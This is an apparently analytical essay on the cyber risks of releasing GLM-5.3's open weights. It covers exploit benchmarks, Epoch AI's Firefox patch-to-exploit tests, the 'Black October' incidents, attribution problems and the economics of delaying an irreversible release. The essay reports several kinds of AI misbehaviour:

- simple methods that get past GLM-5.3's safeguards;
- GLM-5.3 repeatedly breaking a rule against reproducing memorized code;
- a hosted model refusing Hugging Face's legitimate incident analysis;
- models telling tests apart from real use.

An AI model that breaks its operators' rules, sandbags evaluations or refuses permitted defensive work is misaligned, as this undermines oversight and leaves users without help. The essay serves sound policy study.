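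Fasano and colleagues also used simple methods to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells the models that did well in this comparison, but government testers at CAISI had already found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2. That model refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing exploits without a stated criminal purpose. A model that refused those tasks would also have turned away honest security researchers, who ask for the same work.

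These safeguards matter mainly when people use GLM-5.3 through a hosting company. The more important comparison is with the models attackers could use before its release. CAISI tested Mythos Preview and the other closed models with some safeguards switched off, and Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Most criminals' realistic alternative to GLM-5.3 was therefore an earlier open model such as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, both of which scored far lower.

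### Multi-stage attacks

Real break-ins usually involve more than one exploit. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which a model has to plan an attack on a simulated network and recover when part of the attack fails. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of the scenarios and completed three at least once. That article and *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) both report that Irregular had not recorded a better result from an open-weight model.

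Counting the scenarios a model completes "at least once" is generous, because one success in many attempts counts the same as success every time. This measure is appropriate when an attacker can keep trying unnoticed. The success rate per attempt would matter more against a company that spots the first failed attempt and locks the intruder out.

Irregular also planted faults in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined, the model had used code memorized from training. Closed models do this too. Memorized code is little help with a bank's private software, which was not in the model's training data, so the scores probably overstate how well it would do there. That applies equally to criminals and to the bank's own staff looking for faults.

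When Irregular forbade GLM-5.3 to reproduce remembered code, the model repeatedly did so anyway. This is a problem for defenders in particular, because they have to give the model access to systems they care about. An attacker loses little if the model breaks a rule on somebody else's network.

### Repairs that have not reached users

The most direct evidence about timing comes from *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI. The researchers studied the period between Mozilla publishing a fix for its Firefox browser and users receiving it. They gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours to produce a working attack. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. A user who merely visited the attacker's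 web page could have lost files and saved passwords.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Ament and colleagues designed the experiment to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources, but they spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment. That is more than $16,000 for each of the six versions. A criminal group could afford to repeat the whole project, though a lone amateur probably could not, and the group's cost per attack would fall with each new version it targeted.

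Similar attempts on Chrome cost about as much and failed, which shows that GLM-5.3 cannot do this to every well-defended program. The researchers find this only slightly reassuring, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also depended on a second, unpublished vulnerability. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, and they expect the fix to make later attacks of this kind harder. Defenders can sometimes disrupt several attacks by fixing one flaw that those attacks all rely on.

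Closed models could already turn software patches into working exploits. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could do this for 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. The open model GLM-5.3 made the ability available to people whom no company had approved. Ament and colleagues met no refusals from any company that hosted GLM-5.3, but they had described their work as a security exercise.

Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Even if Mozilla put each repair into the next weekly update and every user installed it immediately, a repair published the day after an update would wait six days to ship. Attackers who needed two days to build an exploit would have four days to use it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship and shortening the time they spend in test versions. Both measures would help whether attackers use closed or open models. But an open-source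 project that hides its repairs, even briefly, gives up some of the public checking that supporters of openness value.

Ament and colleagues say they make no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence. Their experiment covers the period after a fix becomes public, when attackers have the advantage, and leaves out the vulnerabilities that Mozilla finds and removes before a version ships.

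### What defenders have done with the models

The best-known defensive use of an open model followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions. Hugging Face asked a commercially hosted model to analyse the attack records, but it refused on safety grounds. Staff then used GLM-5.2, an open model they could run on their own machines without sending attack data or stolen credentials to anyone else. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Ng (2026) calls this a clear example of open models making defence easier.

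The episode is good evidence of a real benefit, though a closed developer could fix part of the problem by approving security teams in advance. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic already make organisations register before using the models best at exploiting vulnerabilities. But registration would not have kept the credentials on Hugging Face's own machines.

Analysing attack records is a different task from writing exploits, and GLM-5.2 managed it with an ExploitBench score of only 21%. The investigation therefore supports keeping a model like GLM-5.2 available much more strongly than it supports publishing GLM-5.3, whose largest gains were in exploitation. One investigation is also too little evidence to estimate how often other defenders run into refusals.

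Zhipu reports much larger numbers, saying its models have found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Each discovery helps defenders only after someone has confirmed the flaw, fixed it and distributed the fix, so the total reflects added work for maintainers as much as added protection. Confirmation can take a lot of effort. In the paper behind CyberGym, one of the tests on which Zhipu reports its scores, people checked 759 crashes and confirmed only 9 new vulnerabilities, or about one in 84, as noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out. Zhipu may have filtered its list much better, but a volunteer who receives reports of unknown quality still has to sort through them.

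Open models can also be good value for routine checks. The security company Semgrep tested how well models detect a common fault in which a program lets people see someone else's records. GLM-5.2, an open model, scored about 39%, and Anthropic's Claude Code scored between 32% and 37%, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. The score combines the share of real faults that a tool finds with the share of its alarms that are genuine. None of these scores is high, but a small company that cannot afford the leading closed models would apparently have done no worse on this task with GLM-5.2.

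The most impressive defensive results so far come from a closed model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. After gaining access to it, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, the Firefox team says that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Mozilla and the other organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme, have helped find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

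Mozilla's experience supports the claim that a careful software owner can use AI to remove faults much faster, but it is less reassuring about how many remain. Its 423 repairs would have left attackers little to find if they covered nearly all of Firefox's serious faults, as in the last row of the invented example, but would barely have changed the risk if they covered half. Ament and colleagues' attacks on Firefox came five months after this burst of repairs, so attackers still had faults to exploit in the autumn.

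Mozilla and the other partners also had their model before attackers had an equally good open one. This is an argument for giving defenders early access, which immediate publication would prevent. Zhipu's two weeks of restricted access applied the same idea over a far shorter period. But somebody has to choose the partners for such programmes, and small projects are easily overlooked. Zhipu's offer to scan the public code of open-source projects for their maintainers could reach some of these projects, but it could have run that service without publishing the weights.

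### Saxe's case against restriction

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that restricting these cyber abilities would hurt defenders most. He published it on 1 July 2026, six weeks before Zhipu announced GLM-5.3. He does not deny that attackers can use capable models, but he thinks the outcome depends on which side adopts them faster and uses them better.

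Saxe expects defenders to gain more than attackers because they have more people and computing power, control the software, and are already losing, so have a strong reason to change. He thinks skilled attackers gain less because a well-resourced team can already break into almost any organisation by traditional means. He adds that tools for writing deceptive messages had been available for several years without transforming attackers' operations. Attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, where dedicated teams would monitor and block them. Restricting closed models would therefore take useful tools away from defenders while attackers continued to use open ones.

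This is a persuasive argument against tight restrictions on closed models, because a closed developer can give defenders broad access and still ban abusers. It is a much weaker argument for open weights. Saxe's proposal for closed models depends on monitoring, which a developer gives up by publishing a model, and he accepts that stronger American open models could give attackers more capability "in the shadows". He wants them anyway, mainly because companies would otherwise run Chinese models on their servers, and Beijing might influence how those models behave. He considers that danger far greater than the help to attackers. Someone who thinks it is smaller, or who would deal with it by restricting which models run on important servers, could accept everything he says about defenders and still oppose publishing the most capable weights.

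Saxe's claim about skilled attackers also leaves out less skilled ones, who may gain more from a model that does the difficult work for them. He takes this possibility seriously in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, which argues that privately run models could transform a criminal economy in which no single task holds everyone back. One operator might supervise several automated attacks at once, which would increase the number of attacks even if the best attackers became no better.

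His list of what defenders should fix includes unpatched software with known vulnerabilities, accounts with more privileges than they need, and logins protected only by a password. Organisations have had remedies for all of these for years but neglected them because the work was tedious or disruptive, or because nobody was responsible for it. AI may make some of this work easier, but the history is also a reason to doubt that defenders will adopt new tools quickly just because they are losing.

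Saxe's most practical point is that restriction alone cannot be enough when several countries produce capable models. A column in Lawfare, a publication about national security law, likewise calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on securing their own and private systems. Fixing security flaws faster would be worthwhile whichever side is right about open release. But even if open models will eventually reach any given level of capability, a delay of several months can matter if defenders use it, as Mozilla did with its early access.

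### Measurements that would help to settle it

Three separate groups found that GLM-5.3 writes exploits either far better than GLM-5.2 or about as well as Mythos Preview, and a fourth watched it complete several long attacks in simulated networks. These tests establish the model's capability, but they are only indirect evidence of uplift, because none of the groups compared attackers who had the model with similar attackers who had only older tools. Epoch AI came closest by recording what an attack cost, but it did not report what the attack would have cost with GLM-5.2 or a hired expert.

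None of the tests measures harm, so they cannot settle the net effect of publishing the weights or the choice of policy.

Two of the missing measurements concern defenders and would be fairly easy to collect.

| Measurement | Who could collect it | Result that favours defenders | Result that favours attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to repair | Software makers, from their update records | Nearly all users have a repair before an exploit is likely to exist | Many users wait days or weeks longer |
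| Adoption by defenders | Hosting companies, project maintainers, surveys of firms | Most important projects scan their code before each release | A few large companies scan, and the rest do not |

Time to repair has to account for the users who update last as well as the average user. Mozilla explains in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that it usually keeps the details of faults private for months after repairing them, to protect people who update late. If 95% of Firefox's roughly 200 million users installed a repair within a day, 10 million would still be exposed on the second day. Zhipu could make its claim more informative by publishing how many of its 2,400 vulnerabilities now have repairs, how long each repair took, and how many users have installed them.

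The share of faults that defenders remove before attackers can find them is a better measure of adoption than the number of companies that have tried a model. Researchers could estimate this share by scanning old versions of widely used programs with GLM-5.3 and checking how many of the confirmed faults the owners had already repaired by the day the model's weights came out. Repeating this a few months later would show whether defenders were catching up. Japan's AI Safety Institute has suggested that organisations use test results like its own to decide which vulnerabilities to repair first, but it has not yet tested whether this improves their decisions.

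The answer probably depends on the kind of software. A browser that updates every week, and whose maker scans its code with the best available models, may become safer as models improve. A hospital device that is updated once a year may become more dangerous, because even if the manufacturer finds more faults, the hospital cannot install repairs any faster. From an average over both, a developer would learn little about which users a release would harm or how long they would need to prepare.

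## What the record after release can prove

Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August 2026. On 6 October, 39 days later, Nathan Lambert compared the warnings about open models with events since the release in a post called "The cyber risk discourse is broken". He argued that little had visibly changed and that the people who had predicted serious harm were heading for failure. A run of critical software flaws and break-ins that security specialists named "Black October" followed later that month, and Lambert revisited his argument on 30 October.

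### Lambert's prediction

GLM-5.3 was about as good at writing exploits as Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, so Lambert treated its release as evidence of what would have happened if Mythos had leaked. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine". He wrote that incidents would have clearly increased, but that this would have looked more like an acceleration than a step change in risk.

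He also said that the people giving the warnings had in effect made a falsifiable prediction that current open-weight models would cause new and substantial harm by crippling digital infrastructure. Based on the evidence he had, he said they were "set up to be wrong".

According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*, Lambert also noted in the October post that public information links most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models, and he admitted that the true answer would take years. That admission is hard to reconcile with a verdict after 39 days. Blanco adds that an attack can happen without anyone tracing it to a particular model.

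Lambert predicted more incidents, so a rise in attacks would not refute him. He gave no figure for distinguishing a step change from an acceleration, which made his forecast almost as hard to check as the ones he criticised.

### What happened in October and November

A disclosed flaw is a fault that somebody has made public. An attack is an attempt to exploit a weakness, whether or not it succeeds, and damage is what the victims lose. News coverage of Black October often confused the three.

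The most widespread flaws were in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. The security company Wiz found them with the help of leading AI models and disclosed them on 21 October, according to Global Rift's *"Black October" Shows How AI Is Changing the Economics of Hacking* (2026). The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that a leak had forced PHP's maintainers to schedule emergency fixes. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, said that attempts to exploit the flaws rose from thousands to millions within hours. Palo Alto Networks confirmed attacks on the management pages of its security equipment, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026). The Netherlands, France, Denmark and Finland took some government websites offline as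 a precaution. The shutdowns did real harm, but they are not evidence that anyone had broken into the sites.

GitLab, which many programmers use to store and manage code, also had to fix two flaws of the highest severity that month (eSecurity Planet, *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update*, 2026). Reports of an attack on the Alpine Linux project show how easily an attempted attack can be confused with a successful one. *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux* (Arghire, 2026) says hackers exploited a GitLab flaw against the project. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) describes an attempt, after which the project rebuilt its server. The rebuild doesn't settle which description is right, because it is a sensible precaution even after a failed attack.

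The largest known loss came on 29 October, when thieves took about $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean state group, and North Korea denied it. Binance said the operation had run for months and relied on fake job interviews and tampered developer tools. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found "no public evidence" that the thieves used AI to break in. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said the thieves had used AI to analyse some of the exchange's source code and that this had cut months of work to a day. If he is right, AI sped up one part of an operation that otherwise used old methods.

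On 30 November, Canadian officials disclosed that they had detected apparently AI-enabled activity on government networks over several weeks. The prime minister confirmed "some data compromise" the next day, but the government has not named the attackers or said which data was compromised.

| Event | Disclosed flaw | Attack | Known damage | Known role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | Several serious flaws | Millions of attempts | Some government sites offline as a precaution | Researchers used it to find the flaws |
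| GitLab | Two of the highest severity | At least one, on Alpine Linux | A rebuilt server | Unclear |
| Binance | None named | Succeeded | About $6 billion | Disputed |
| Canadian government | None named | Succeeded | Some data compromised | Apparent use by the attackers |

Industry-wide figures conflict. Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms, and most reported dramatic increases in breaches in October. Many put the rise at 30% to 100%, some relative to October 2025 and others relative to the rest of 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). The Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. But Global Rift reports that Rapid7 counted 41% more incidents while serious breaches held steady, and that Sophos and Huntress saw no change in the number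 of breaches.

Demand for help can also grow faster than successful attacks do. Wiz received three times as many requests as before to investigate suspected breaches. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) describes staff struggling with false alarms as well as real attacks. There is good evidence that attempted attacks rose sharply in October, but weaker evidence of a general rise in serious damage, because a single theft accounts for so much of the known loss.

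### What Lambert kept and what he qualified

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his earlier post but said he was nervous about it. He thought a flaw was only one of several conditions needed for harm. Epoch AI's attack on Firefox, for example, worked only on people who visited the attacker's web page. He thought cryptocurrency was a poor guide to new harm because the industry has a long history of thefts. He read the reports of overworked incident responders as a sign that the system was working.

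He partly withdrew the word "fine". He now expected the software industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works, and thought "fine" would understate this to anyone who had not expected a turbulent period. He said he should have given more credit to those in the AI safety community who had spoken reasonably of a new era of instability. He stressed that he is not a security expert. He now distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure actually failing, and thought that only the first had happened so far.

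Some critics told Lambert that the people he was criticising had never predicted a true disaster. He cited a few statements he found exaggerated and argued that the impression a warning leaves matters regardless of its exact wording. That is a fair point about public debate, but it doesn't help establish whether GLM-5.3 caused harm. If the critics are right that the warnings were milder, the quiet weeks before 6 October are weaker evidence against those warnings, but the warnings also give less reason to withhold a model.

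Lambert's point about Binance holds up well, since the thieves' main methods predate these models. His reading of the overworked responders is harder to accept, because a system that turns victims away has run out of capacity, at least for a while. He mentions that the Firefox attack requires getting the victim to a web page, but that is a small obstacle, because criminals lure people to web pages every day.

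### How much a quiet month proves

Bayes' rule says how far an observation should move someone between two views. Suppose that one person thinks serious harm from GLM-5.3 is coming and another thinks it is not. Let *a* be the chance of visible harm in the first month if the first view is right, *b* the chance if the second is right, and *p* the probability a reader gives the first view beforehand. After a month with no visible harm, that probability becomes

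p × (1 − a) ÷ [p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × (1 − b)]

With invented values of 30% for *a*, 5% for *b* and even odds at the start, the result is

0.5 × 0.70 ÷ (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 42%

A month without visible harm should therefore lower an undecided reader's confidence in the warning only from 50% to 42%. If the warning had implied a 90% chance of visible harm in the first month, the same result would lower it to about 10%. The table extends the calculation to longer periods, assuming that the chances stay the same each month and the months are independent.

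| Monthly chance of visible harm if the warning is right | After 1 quiet month | After 3 | After 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 46% | 42% |
| 30% | 42% | 29% | 14% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.1% | Almost zero |

Lambert's 39 days were thus strong evidence against expecting immediate catastrophe but weak evidence against expecting trouble within a year or two. The starting estimate also matters. With *a* at 30%, a reader who began at 90% would still be at 87% after one quiet month.

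"Visible" also hides a second step, because harm counts against Lambert's view only if somebody notices it and connects it with the model. Even if the warning implied a 90% chance of serious harm in the first month, and investigators publicly traced a third of such harm to its source, the chance of seeing it would be

0.90 × 1/3 = 30%

So when attribution is poor, even an alarming forecast can survive a quiet month almost unharmed.

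The same rule limits what critics of open release can conclude from October. An attack that investigators had firmly traced to GLM-5.3 would be the "visible harm" in the example, and would move even odds to 86% (0.30 ÷ 0.35). A general wave of attacks is much weaker evidence, because closed models were also improving and might have caused it on their own. Suppose the chance of such a wave was 60% if GLM-5.3 was making a serious difference and 40% if it was not. Seeing the wave would then move even odds only to 60%. Anyone who said it was too early to draw conclusions from the lack of attacks in September should be just as careful about the attacks in October.

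### Why warnings need dates and sizes

These calculations need a value for *a*, and most warnings don't include one. Fasano and colleagues, for instance, concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors. A reader can accept this claim about capability without knowing how much damage to expect by a given date, so the amount of damage in a single month doesn't test it.

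A forecast that events could test might read as follows, with invented figures.

> We think there is a 60% chance that by 31 August 2027, investigators will have published evidence that attackers used GLM-5.3, or a model built from it, in at least three break-ins that each cost the victim more than $50 million.

A sceptic could answer that the chance is 10%. A reader who started out undecided would then give the warning about a 31% chance of being right if the date passed without three such cases, and about 86% if they occurred. Both sides would also have agreed beforehand on what counts, so they wouldn't have to argue over whether a rise of 30% to 100% in breaches is an "acceleration".

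The forecast harm has to be large enough to stand out from what would have happened anyway. Binance lost four times the $1.5 billion that North Korean hackers took from the exchange Bybit in 2025, but thefts of this kind were setting records long before GLM-5.3 existed, so a forecast of "a record theft" could come true even if the model played no part. The forecast's deadline has to leave time for attackers to learn the model, carry out their plans and get caught, so one month is too short for almost any forecast about serious crime.

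### Tracing an attack to a model

Public reports of attacks involving AI often do not name the model used. By 17 November 2026, the public database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) listed 289 reported cases since January 2023 in which attackers had used AI or credibly seemed to have done so. It classified the evidence of AI use as confirmed in 146 of them. The reports named a model in only 119 cases (41%), and 201 cases relied on a single independent publisher.

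The number of listed cases grew from 80 in 2025 to 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. Cases in which AI carried out part of the attack itself, instead of just assisting a person, rose from 13 to 79. The compilers warn that they count only cases that people noticed and published. More attention to AI would raise the totals even if attackers' habits stayed the same.

Investigators have traced attacks to open-weight models before. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that sent requests to Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5-Coder through Hugging Face's hosting service. The malware contained the requests, so investigators could see which model it used. Qwen 2.5-Coder was far weaker than GLM-5.3. According to Blanco, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, and the public accounts of the PHP attacks, the Binance theft and the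 Canadian breach do not identify an open-weight model either.

In an October case, researchers found that partners of two ransomware gangs had used AI agents in break-ins aimed at an estimated 62 organisations. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) reports that the partners ran the agents on "commercial models" through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. OpenRouter offers both open and closed models, so it remains unclear which kind they used. The researchers learned of the operation only because the attackers had left a directory exposed on the internet, with records of 8,257 messages to the models.

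Misuse of closed models leaves more traces. The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) reports on a hacker who used Anthropic's programming tool to help steal data from four organisations. Anthropic also publishes accounts of misuse it has stopped. Otto's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) describes one from September, which covered a spying campaign against more than 20 organisations. Zhipu can't write such an account about people who run GLM-5.3 on their own machines.

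Investigators can still recover records from attackers' own computers. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses logs that the security group Cisco Talos collected this way, though the study covers cloud-based AI. Companies that host open models can keep records too, so the gap in the records is largest for skilled groups with their own hardware, who are also among the attackers people most want to know about.

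This difference can distort the count. Suppose attackers use closed models in 100 attacks and open models in another 100, and investigators name the model in 60% of the first group and 10% of the second. The public record would contain 60 attacks with closed models and 10 with open ones, so closed models would seem to account for 86% of attacks when the true share was half. Lambert's observation that closed models appear in most known attacks may be correct and still be weak evidence of what attackers prefer.

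Identifying the model used in an attack also does not prove that the model made the attack possible. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes a single operator who used 12 AI agents against organisations in 11 countries. To learn whether a particular model had made such a campaign possible, investigators would have to know whether the operator could have done the same with an older model.

### Late harm and successful defence

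Serious break-ins take time, and victims often discover them late. The Binance operation ran for months before the theft, so it may well have begun before anyone could download GLM-5.3. The Canadian government announced the activity several weeks after detecting it. An attack that began with GLM-5.3 on the day of its release could easily have still been unknown to the public on 6 October. Harm from a model may also keep appearing after better models have replaced it.

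If attackers fail because people fixed the flaws in time, the outcome looks the same as if the danger had never existed. *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, a podcast Lambert recorded with Florian Brand in late October, links to a comment by the security specialist John Hultquist that the PHP flaws had not yet caused a disaster. That may be partly because people made emergency fixes and governments took websites offline.

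But people who gave the warnings cannot credit every quiet month to the defenders without evidence that a defence helped. If the PHP fixes prevented harm, websites that installed them late should have suffered more break-ins than similar ones that installed them early. If both groups fared equally well, the attacks were probably less dangerous than they seemed. Records of who installed an update may also overstate who was safe, since Alpine Linux found that upgrading GitLab alone had left the underlying flaw open.

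The record should also include losses from defence, such as Wiz's extra investigations and the websites that went offline, even if no thief gained anything. Lambert comes close to accepting this in his revised post when he calls the coming change expensive.

### What incident reports would have to record

After a series of testing failures at AI laboratories, Thallam (2026) suggested in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that Congress could require AI incident reports. To help with open weights, such a system would need to collect reports from more than the laboratories, because victims, the firms that help them, hosting companies and the police have most of the relevant facts.

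| What to record | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| When the attack began, when the victim noticed and when the public learned of it | Whether a given release could have played a part |
| Whether the event was a flaw, a failed attack, a break-in or a loss | How many attacks lead to damage |
| The model and version, including "unknown" | Whether open or closed models appear more often |
| Where the model ran, and whether anyone had altered it | Whether a provider or host could have stopped it |
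| What work the model did and how investigators know | Whether AI ran the attack or polished an email |
| Losses, including the cost of responding | How serious the harm was |
| What stopped the attack, if anything did | Whether a quiet period reflects good defence |

Reports also need a comparison group. An increase in AI-assisted attacks might mean only that criminals who once worked by hand now use AI, so the reporting system should also record similar attacks carried out without AI. For the most serious cases, testers could give the same task to an older open model under controlled conditions. If an attack used GLM-5.3, for example, and GLM-5.2 completed the same task just as easily, the release of GLM-5.3 would have contributed little to the attack.

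Victims often dislike publicity, so they might report more fully to a body that kept their names private and published only totals. Criminals will not report at all. Police could partly make up for that by checking every computer they seize from hackers for downloaded models, even when the case doesn't seem to involve AI. If they checked 50 such computers and found no open-weight models, then probably fewer than about 6% of hackers like those they catch would be using one privately. That would be a much better reason for calm than Lambert had on 6 October, because someone would have looked where the evidence should be.

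## Who carries the burden of proof when release cannot be undone

Evidence from incident reports or seized computers becomes available only after a model's weights are public, when nobody can recall them. Developers and governments therefore have to decide with little evidence, and the decision often depends on which side has to prove its case. When nobody yet understands a model's risks, its developer may publish it if critics must show that it is dangerous, but the model stays private if the developer must show that it is safe.

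### The value of waiting

A developer that withholds a model can still release it later, but release cannot be undone. Economists have studied this kind of choice since *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), which considered whether to preserve land or permanently develop it. If people will later learn more about the value of preserving the land, developing it now gives up the chance to use that knowledge. Arrow and Fisher called the value of keeping this chance quasi-option value.

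The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that may contain valuable genetic information. After a period of waiting, the owner learns whether it does. Clearing the forest at that point is worth 140 either way, while keeping it is worth 320 in total if the information is valuable and 60 if it is not. An owner who waits can choose the better option in either case. An owner who clears the forest today gives up any chance of the 320, and one who commits to preserving it permanently may get only 60.

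Waiting has value only if the owner will learn something in the meantime. An irreversible action can still be justified. Arrow and Fisher wrote that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which people should then weigh against the costs as usual.

The argument also changes if the only way to learn is to act. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, give the example of a company that may have to drill off the California coast to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. They agree that this strengthens the case for some development, but think people can more often learn through separate research.

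A developer can fine-tune a model privately to find out whether it helps hackers, but cannot find out in private what thousands of outsiders will build with it. Supporters of open release can therefore fairly say that some benefits and harms will show up only afterwards. Even so, a developer could learn about some of these effects before a full release by publishing a smaller model from the same family, or by giving the weights to a few outside teams.

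### A break-even example

Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing a model now would bring benefits worth 120, but the model has a probability p of being dangerous, in which case it would cause harm worth 1,000. Waiting for a test would cut the benefits to 100. The test catches 80% of dangerous models and never fails a safe one, and the developer will not publish a model that fails.

value of releasing now = 120 − 1,000p

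value of waiting = 100 × (1 − p) + 0.2p × (100 − 1,000) = 100 − 280p

The term 0.2p is the chance that the model is dangerous and the test misses it. Waiting is better if 720p is greater than 20, or p is above about 2.8%.

If p is 5%, releasing now is worth 70 and waiting is worth 86. Someone who compared only immediate release with never releasing would publish, because the benefits outweigh the expected harm until p reaches 12%. Between 2.8% and 12%, publishing today is better than never publishing, but testing first is better still. Above about 36%, the developer should not publish even a model that passes, because the test misses too many dangerous ones.

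The break-even point moves when the assumptions change. Each row below changes one of them.

| Change to the example | Waiting is better if p is above |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8% |
| The test wrongly stops 10% of safe models | 4.1% |
| The test wrongly stops 20% of safe models | 5.4% |
| The test catches only half of dangerous models | 4.4% |
| The delay cuts the benefits to 60 instead of 100 | 8.0% |
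| A rival has a 50% chance of publishing an equivalent model during the wait | 5.6% |
| The test catches no dangerous models | Waiting is never better |

When a false alarm keeps a safe model from being released, the public loses the model's whole benefit, which makes waiting less attractive. False alarms are a realistic problem, since AI models outscored virologists on written questions in 2025 but did not significantly help novices in the laboratory. A false alarm does less harm if the developer responds by examining the model more closely instead of shelving it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so tests may also be getting worse at catching dangerous abilities before release.

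The row about a rival assumes that its model would bring the same benefits as a late release, carry the same danger, and do the harm whether or not the first developer also publishes. If r is the chance that the rival publishes during the wait, then

break-even p = 2.8% ÷ (1 − r)

At r = 75%, the break-even point is about 11%. If the rival is certain to publish, waiting achieves nothing. The value of r depends on both the competition and the length of the wait. Few rivals would catch up during a two-week delay like Zhipu's, but many might during a year.

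A developer can also reduce the losses from waiting by offering the model through a monitored service during the test. Customers then get some of the benefits early, and the developer can still withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Khawam, Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because the US government had required a licence for giving any foreign person access to them, and the company could not check every user's nationality. If the restriction was a mistake, the harm was temporary, since Anthropic's customers lost access for weeks rather than permanently.

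### Permission by default

Withholding model weights can also have lasting effects. In AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), the policy writer Ben Brooks warns of "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies depend on a few companies for technology they can't inspect or adapt. Once they build their work around those companies' services, allowing open models later might not restore competition.

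If waiting in this example also carried a 1% chance of lasting harm from concentrated control, with that harm also valued at 1,000, the break-even point would rise from 2.8% to 4.2%. A single delay of a few months is unlikely to cause such harm. A permanent policy of keeping open models well behind closed ones might, so Brooks's warning is a much better argument against that policy than against testing one model.

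Brooks wants governments to permit powerful open models by default. They should restrict a model only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce, and only if the evidence meets a minimum level of confidence. He points out that the developer's safeguards are only one of several protections, since banks can block suspicious payments and suppliers can control the ingredients of dangerous weapons. He also complains that laws exempting cheaper models create a "regulatory cliff", where a developer whose model crosses the limit suddenly faces liability for what strangers do with it.

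He admits that an open model is easier to misuse than an equivalent closed one and may be impossible to withdraw. His claim that even the best models gave bad actors only "negligible advantages" was more plausible in August 2025 than it is now, because researchers have since used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on recent versions of Firefox. But a government could accept those results and still follow his rule, since it depends on the current evidence.

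Brooks does not say how much confidence is enough. He treats risk as a product of probability, consequence and confidence in the estimates, so a poorly understood danger can look small. But if an expert thinks the chance of harm is between 1% and 9%, with an average of 5%, the expected harm is the same as for a well-established 5%. The uncertainty is a reason to run a test, because the result could change the decision. Brooks would also weigh "proven" risks against "countervailing benefits", but does not ask for the benefits to be proven.

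Brooks's practical proposals are less one-sided. If necessary, he would require developers of the most capable models to get outside evaluations before release, share the results with government institutes and document the reasons for their decision. This is close to the waiting option in the example, so Brooks and Amodei agree on a good deal. But after a bad result, Amodei wants the government to be able to block the release, whereas Brooks would allow that only if the evidence met his standard.

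### Precaution on both sides

Precautionary principles place more of the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something risky. The version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, is fairly mild. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe.

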